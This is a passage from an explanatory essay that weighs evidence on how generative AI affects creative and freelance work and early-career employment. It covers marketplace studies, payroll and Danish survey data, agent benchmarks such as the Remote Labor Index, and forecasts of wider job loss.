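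Spillovers are a much smaller problem in the experiment on search summaries, since hiding a summary from one person does not change what anybody else sees. But the experiment can't measure how publishers might respond if Google removed summaries for everyone, such as by hiring more writers or putting up more paywalls, because a few hundred people are too few for publishers to notice. It therefore estimates how summaries affect clicks when websites stay the same.

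A stock image site could run a similar experiment by admitting generated pictures to randomly chosen clusters of keywords, with related keywords such as "tennis ball" and "tennis racket" in the same cluster. This would remove the need to compare ordinary pictures with branded ones. It would still miss customers who leave the site, and it would not show what would have happened if the generator had never trained on the site's pictures.

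The table compares the main designs. "Too large" and "too small" refer to the estimated loss unless otherwise noted. The biases point in different directions, and the overall direction is unknown for several studies, so averaging the results would not reliably remove the bias.

| Study | Source of variation | Comparison group | Most serious threat | Likely direction of bias | Meaning of replacement |
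|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and Sen, search | Random hiding of summaries | People with summaries hidden | Paid desktop users, followed for two weeks | Little for these users, unknown for others | Work-level substitution |
| Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, Wikipedia | Launch of summaries in the United States | German and French articles | Language editions drifting apart | Unknown | Work-level substitution |
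| Zhang and colleagues, Reddit | Expansion of summaries abroad | Explicit communities | Different trends | Gain too small if the earlier American launch helped, otherwise unknown | None on average, since comments rose |
| Goldberg and Lam, stock images | Site's decision to admit generated pictures | Branded pictures | Different customers and trends | Unknown, but total loss too small if customers left the site | Market dilution and crowd-out |
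| Kim and colleagues, Pixiv | Launch of NovelAI's generator | Comic artists | Comics partly exposed, people who quit missing | Too small for uploads, possibly too large for bookmarks | Crowd-out and dilution of attention |
| Zhang and colleagues, Mihuashi | Leak of NovelAI's model | Wallpaper orders | Only two categories | Unknown | Labour substitution |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues, novels | Spread of AI text over time | No unaffected genre | General changes in demand | Unknown | Market dilution |
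| Demirci and colleagues, freelance posts | ChatGPT's release | Data entry, audio and video jobs | End of the pandemic boom | Too large if writing had boomed more, too small if AI also replaced data entry | Labour substitution |
| Liu and colleagues, freelance markets | ChatGPT's release | Less exposed markets | Exposure scores and the end of the boom | Unknown for posts, possibly too large for bids | Labour substitution |
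| Hui and colleagues, Upwork | Releases of ChatGPT and image generators | Less affected occupations | Closed accounts missing | Probably too small | Labour substitution |
| Qiao and colleagues, translation | ChatGPT's release | Construction design | Interest rates reducing construction | Too small | Labour substitution |
| Peukert and colleagues, Unsplash | Inclusion in an AI dataset | Eligible photographers left out | Unequal upload rates at the start | Too large | Crowd-out |

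## What the results imply for forecasts of wider job loss

The market studies measure what buyers and creators did after a new tool appeared. Forecasts of job loss usually start from what AI can do and extrapolate to how many people will have work. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) contrasts two very different forecasts. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10–20%. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over ten years. Although one forecast is about jobs and the other about productivity, they would be hard to reconcile.

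### How forecasters get from tasks to jobs

Many forecasts start from exposure. Eloundou and colleagues rated the tasks in O*NET, an American database of occupations, by whether a language model could save time on them. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* reports their estimate that about 80% of American workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and that about 19% could see more than half affected.

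A task counts as exposed whether AI would replace the worker or just help them finish sooner, so exposure scores are not forecasts of job loss. If half of an occupation's working time goes on exposed tasks, people use AI for 60% of that work, and AI cuts the time that portion takes by 40%, then each unit of output takes 12% less human time (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4), although the exposure score is 50%. The number of jobs lost also depends on how much more of the output people buy.

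Other forecasters give AI systems real tasks, record how often the systems succeed, and extend the trend. This replaces raters' guesses with test results, but it still doesn't show whether AI that can do a task will eliminate a job. A third approach is to study employment directly. This avoids having to infer job loss from what AI can do, but makes it much harder to separate AI's effect from everything else that affects hiring.

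Market studies help with the middle steps of a job-loss forecast. The freelance estimates show that clients stop ordering some kinds of work, and the study of anime commissions gives a rough idea of how orders respond when prices fall. None of these studies measures how long the work takes or tracks where people work after they leave a marketplace.

### From units sold to hours worked

Let Q be the number of units sold and h the average human hours that go into each one. Total human hours are

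H = Q × h

so, comparing a later period (1) with an earlier one (0),

H₁/H₀ = (Q₁/Q₀) × (h₁/h₀)

In the published figures for Mihuashi, orders rose to 2.21 times their former level, so total hours would fall only if hours per order dropped below about 45% (1/2.21) of their former level. With the corrected figure of 3.35 times, hours per order would have to drop below about 30%. Some of that drop could happen without AI, because most of the extra orders were cheap personal ones, which may be simpler drawings.

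How much employment a price cut can protect depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε. Suppose hours per unit fall to a fraction r of their earlier level and the price falls in the same proportion. With a constant elasticity, the number of units sold is multiplied by r^ε, so

H₁/H₀ = r^(1+ε)

The table shows what happens when each unit takes half as long to make.

| Price elasticity | Units sold | Total human hours |
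|---|---|---|
| 0 | no change | −50% |
| −0.2 | +15% | −43% |
| −0.5 | +41% | −29% |
| −1 | +100% | no change |
| −1.9 | +273% | +87% |

When demand barely responds to price, employment falls by nearly as much as the time saved per unit. A company that has to publish its accounts in two languages won't order a version in a third language because the price of translation has halved. In the earlier example, where each unit took 12% less time, an elasticity of −0.5 would reduce total hours by about 6%.

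The last row uses the rough estimate from Mihuashi, and it is optimistic in two ways. First, sellers may keep part of the saving. If hours per unit halved but the price fell by only 29%, total hours would fall by about 4%, even with an elasticity of −1.9. Second, machines may produce the extra units. In the stock image study, a market that would have sold 100 human-made pictures sold about 72 human-made pictures and 110 generated ones. If working time moves in line with sales, each generated picture would need to take about a quarter as long as a human-made one to keep total hours from falling, and most generated pictures probably take far less time than that.

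Lower total hours may not mean fewer people in work. Illustrators may keep drawing for less money, or work fewer hours and take a second job. Customers who save money on pictures will spend it on something else, which creates work in other industries. A study of one marketplace can't detect either effect.

### Young workers on American payrolls

The most detailed American evidence comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed firms that appear in ADP's records every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups, ranked by Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores.

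Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was 19% lower than it would have been had it kept pace with the other groups (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). The shortfall had been 15% in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap. Total employment rose by about 6% in the sample and by about 4% in the most exposed group, so there was no sign of general displacement.

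The 19% mostly reflects employers hiring fewer young workers, so it is not the share of young people who lost their jobs. Separations, which include both dismissals and resignations, fell at least as much among young workers in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. Exposed occupations employed about 57% of this age group at the start. If they had grown by 10% instead of shrinking by 11%, the age group would have had about 12% more jobs. Since under a tenth of the sample is aged 22 to 25, that is at most about 1.2% of all the jobs in it. The net loss is probably smaller, because some of the young people who weren't hired in exposed occupations will have taken jobs in the comparison group.

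Employment of young workers fell most in occupations where people mainly asked Anthropic's model Claude to do tasks for them, and did not fall in the same way where people mainly used it to help them do the tasks themselves. This difference gives some reason to suspect that AI is involved in the decline.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not causal estimates, and they test several rival explanations. Controlling for occupations' sensitivity to interest rates leaves the gap between the most and least exposed groups almost unchanged, at about 18 percentage points. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap to 9 points. Controlling for interest rates, education and remote work together reduces it to 8 points, which is no longer distinguishable from zero. These drops are hard to interpret because AI may be best at the kind of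 knowledge people learn at university, in which case the education control removes part of AI's effect along with other influences.

The pandemic explains only part of the decline. By mid-2020, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations had risen about 13 points relative to the least exposed, and it has since fallen about 30. A return to normal would account for the first 13 points of that fall. The remaining 17 came after late 2022, when the gap was already back to its earlier level.

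A more serious problem is that national data show a much smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap for young workers was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a government survey. The survey's estimate is uncertain enough that the true gap could easily be zero. The two sources agree on professional, information and financial services, where the gap is 23.1 points in the ADP sample and 21.3 in the survey. They disagree mainly on education, health and public administration. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey, which explains part of the difference. They also warn against applying the size of their result to the whole economy, which seems right. The evidence for office work in business services is much stronger than the evidence for young workers in general.

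### Danish employers that adopted chatbots

Humlum and Vestergaard could see which employers and workers used AI, which ADP's anonymous records can't show. They and Denmark's statistics agency surveyed people in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including journalists, marketing professionals, software developers and teachers. The late 2024 round had 25,000 respondents at 7,000 workplaces. They linked the answers to official monthly records of earnings and hours up to December 2024, and used difference-in-differences to compare adopters with non-adopters.

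Two years after ChatGPT's release, they found no effect on earnings or hours, and their margins of error rule out average effects larger than 2%. They also found no effect among people who used chatbots every day or said they saved more than an hour a day. Total hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not change relative to those at other workplaces.

Jobs for early-career workers declined in several of the exposed occupations, as in the United States, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that adoption could have lowered these workers' share of employment by at most 0.14 percentage points, out of an actual fall of about 0.6. They call this a small fraction, but it means adoption could explain up to nearly a quarter of the decline.

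Like other relative estimates, this one misses any effect shared by adopting and non-adopting workplaces, which Humlum and Vestergaard call the "missing intercept". If every employer froze junior hiring because it expected AI to do the work soon, adopters would look no different from non-adopters. Many workers at non-adopting workplaces also used AI. About 40% of those whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots had used one at work, although only about 7% did so daily.

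Humlum and Vestergaard give several reasons to think the effect missing from their estimates is small. The 11 occupations' share of all hours and earnings in Denmark stayed at about 20%, and 99.5% of workers who didn't use chatbots said AI had not affected their earnings. These checks are fairly convincing for total employment but less so for hiring freezes, since the survey could not include people who had not been hired.

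| | Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Humlum and Vestergaard |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | More and less exposed occupations | Adopters and non-adopters in the same occupations |
| End of data | June 2026 | December 2024 |
| Young workers in exposed jobs | Employment 19% short of less exposed peers | Decline in several occupations, but no faster at adopting workplaces |
| Main risk | Blaming AI for other changes in exposed occupations | Missing effects that adopters and non-adopters share |

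Both studies therefore found that early-career jobs declined in exposed occupations, and they differ mainly on whether AI was the cause. Interest rates, a general reluctance to hire, or employers cutting junior hiring in anticipation of AI could explain both results. The American data also cover 18 more months, during which AI became much more capable. In the United States, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell most, by about 19%, in the states that used Claude most. This is consistent with AI causing the decline, but those states may also have more technology firms, which had other reasons to cut hiring.

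### Writers, artists and translators in national records

The ADP sample and the Danish earnings records both cover employees, so they provide little evidence about most of the people in the marketplace studies. The ADP sample is also limited to full-time employees, few of them at firms with fewer than ten people. A novelist, or an illustrator living on commissions, would normally appear in neither dataset.

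Of the 11 Danish occupations, journalists and marketing professionals are the most relevant here. Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect of chatbots on either group's earnings or employment, but the margins of error for single occupations are wide. Makridis similarly concluded that American artists' tasks have shifted without immediate harm to employment. The Danish data don't cover translators, but Qiao and colleagues' freelance data suggest that they were hit unusually hard.

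National payroll records can show stable employment while freelancers lose a lot of work. Suppose a country has 700 employed translators and 300 freelance translators, all working equal hours, and agencies respond to AI by sending freelancers 30% less work. Translators' total hours fall by 9%, but payroll records show no change. The employees may keep their jobs because agencies can cut freelance work first. Stable employment of staff writers is therefore weak evidence against the freelance results.

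### Why freelance markets react first

The conditions that expose freelancers to AI also make them unrepresentative of the workforce. They deliver their work as files, which a model can produce directly, whereas a nurse or an electrician has to work in person. They also sell separate tasks, while most employees have a mixture of duties. If AI takes over the blog posts that fill 30% of a marketing employee's time, her employer still needs her for the other 70%, but a freelancer who sells only blog posts loses all her work.

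A department with ten such employees could eventually run with seven if the manager didn't replace people who left. That would take years, and it would appear first as reduced hiring, which is what the American payrolls show. Many employees will get other work to do. In the Danish survey, 85% of chatbot users said they put the time they saved into other tasks, and some had new duties such as checking AI output.

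Jobs also differ in how much error they can tolerate. A blogger can use a slightly odd picture of a tennis ball, but a mistranslated dosage on a medicine label could kill someone. A person therefore has to check every line of the label, which may use up much of the time saved. For this reason, a 30% fall in posts for writing jobs can't be applied to staff writers, let alone to office workers in general.

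But freelance markets are a useful early signal because clients decide with every order whether they need a person. The Brookings article on the Upwork study, by the same researchers, acknowledges that the results may not carry over to traditional employment, but forecasts that the losses will persist and perhaps accelerate as AI improves. Job posts for content writing on Upwork did keep falling into 2026.

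Early gains may be a less reliable guide to later effects than early losses. If Qiao and colleagues are right that an occupation's gains can turn into losses but not the reverse, web developers' higher earnings in 2023 are no evidence that developers will gain from the AI of 2027.

### Agents that complete whole projects

Most of the market estimates concern models from 2022 and 2023, which could draft a blog post but not carry out a long project. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents, which work through tasks by themselves, on real freelance work. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 projects in 23 fields, including design, architecture, video animation and software. The projects total more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000, an average of about 25 hours and $580 each.

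Three human evaluators compare the agent's work on each project with what a paid professional delivered, and the majority decides. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the score as the percentage of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good, at a standard a paying client would accept. Scale Labs, which helped develop the index, reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators.

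Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reports that the best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved the higher score, about twice that of the next best model. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* notes that the evaluators could test it on only 218 of the projects before the American government restricted access to the model. If it had failed all the remaining projects, it would still have scored 14.6%. Developers have released stronger models since July, so the score is probably out of date.

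If agents succeed on 16% of projects, freelancers could lose more or less than 16% of their work. Suppose a client tries an agent first on every $580 project and hires a person whenever it fails. The client saves an average of about $93 per project in freelancer fees, so trying the agent first is worthwhile only if running it and checking its work cost less than that. Freelancers could lose more than 16% because the index measures whether AI matches a professional, and some clients will accept a worse result at a much lower price. A café owner who needs a logo, for example, may not need professional quality.

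In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) argue that AI that scores better on tests like this should also be more useful in practice, but that even high scores would not mean AI could take over whole digital professions. The projects in the test are well defined and self-contained, while much professional work consists of finding out what needs doing. This is a good reason not to extend the results to employees, but it applies less to freelancers, many of whom sell self-contained projects.

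Other tests show faster progress. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measure "time horizons" for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. The horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year.

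The Remote Labor Index projects take about 25 hours on average, and the best agent succeeded on 16% of them, rather than the half expected from time horizons. Newer models and a few very long projects could explain some of the difference, but so could the kind of task. A computer can check whether code runs, but a person has to judge whether an animation is good enough to sell. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI systems designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Forecasts based on time horizons are therefore likely to be too early about when AI will take over creative work that depends on taste.

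Employment has changed much more slowly than these measures. While time horizons grew many times over, the employment shortfall for young American workers went from 15% to 19%. Employers may be slow to reorganise, in which case larger job losses are still to come. Or the remaining parts of most jobs may be much harder to automate than the test tasks. The market studies cannot distinguish between these explanations, because nearly all of their data end before capable agents existed.

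### Which forecasts the evidence supports or strains

An exposure score is a poor forecast of job losses. Total employment in the most exposed American occupations grew by about 4% after ChatGPT's release, and Danish workers who adopted chatbots worked as many hours as before. But in the freelance results, some clients stopped paying people to write, so a forecast that AI will have no effect on employment is also poor. The evidence best fits uneven losses, concentrated among freelancers who sell separable digital tasks and possibly among young people looking for a first job.

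Amodei's forecast that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear by mid-2030 could still prove right, but only if losses sped up considerably. The gap for young workers in exposed occupations grew by about four percentage points in the year to June 2026. At that rate it would reach roughly 35% by the end of his five-year period, and AI may not have caused all of it. Sales and job posts can't test Acemoglu's forecast, which is about productivity across the economy.

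Optimists can point to demand that grows when prices fall, and to new tasks and better jobs. The earnings of Danish chatbot users who changed occupation grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other workers, though people often change occupation for better pay. Pessimists can reply that freelance work shows what happens when buyers can switch to AI without delay, and that employers are making the same switch more slowly. Both accounts fit the data up to 2024, but the optimistic one depends more on people remaining necessary for each unit of output.

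Some forecasters expect that to change very soon. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. The update also forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

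Their most important evidence is an estimate in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. METR's range is 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The forecasters' record is mixed. Progress was slower than they predicted in an earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put the actual pace at about 65% of the predicted one, and later at about 75%. Their more recent model seems to have underestimated the speed-up. In August it gave less than a 4% chance of one as large as they now infer from METR's estimate.

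Market studies can't test this forecast, because how clients reacted to the first version of ChatGPT is no evidence about when a far more capable system will arrive. The studies do suggest that buyers of writing and simple design would switch to such a system within months of its arrival. The Danish results are much less reassuring here than they look, because they describe tools that helped employees, and a system that could do the whole job would give employers less reason to keep those employees.

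Elastic demand would not protect jobs in that case either. If AI cut the human time per drawing by 99% and the elasticity stayed at −1.9, the formula would predict 63 times as many hours of work for illustrators, but only if people commissioned about 6,300 times as many drawings. Demand would stop growing long before that, so an elasticity estimated from moderate price cuts can't be used to predict what happens when AI does nearly all the work.

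If AI began to displace workers widely, payroll data should show more separations, and employment losses among experienced workers, not just new ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found neither up to June 2026, though they cite early evidence from California of more layoffs among graduates in jobs exposed to AI.
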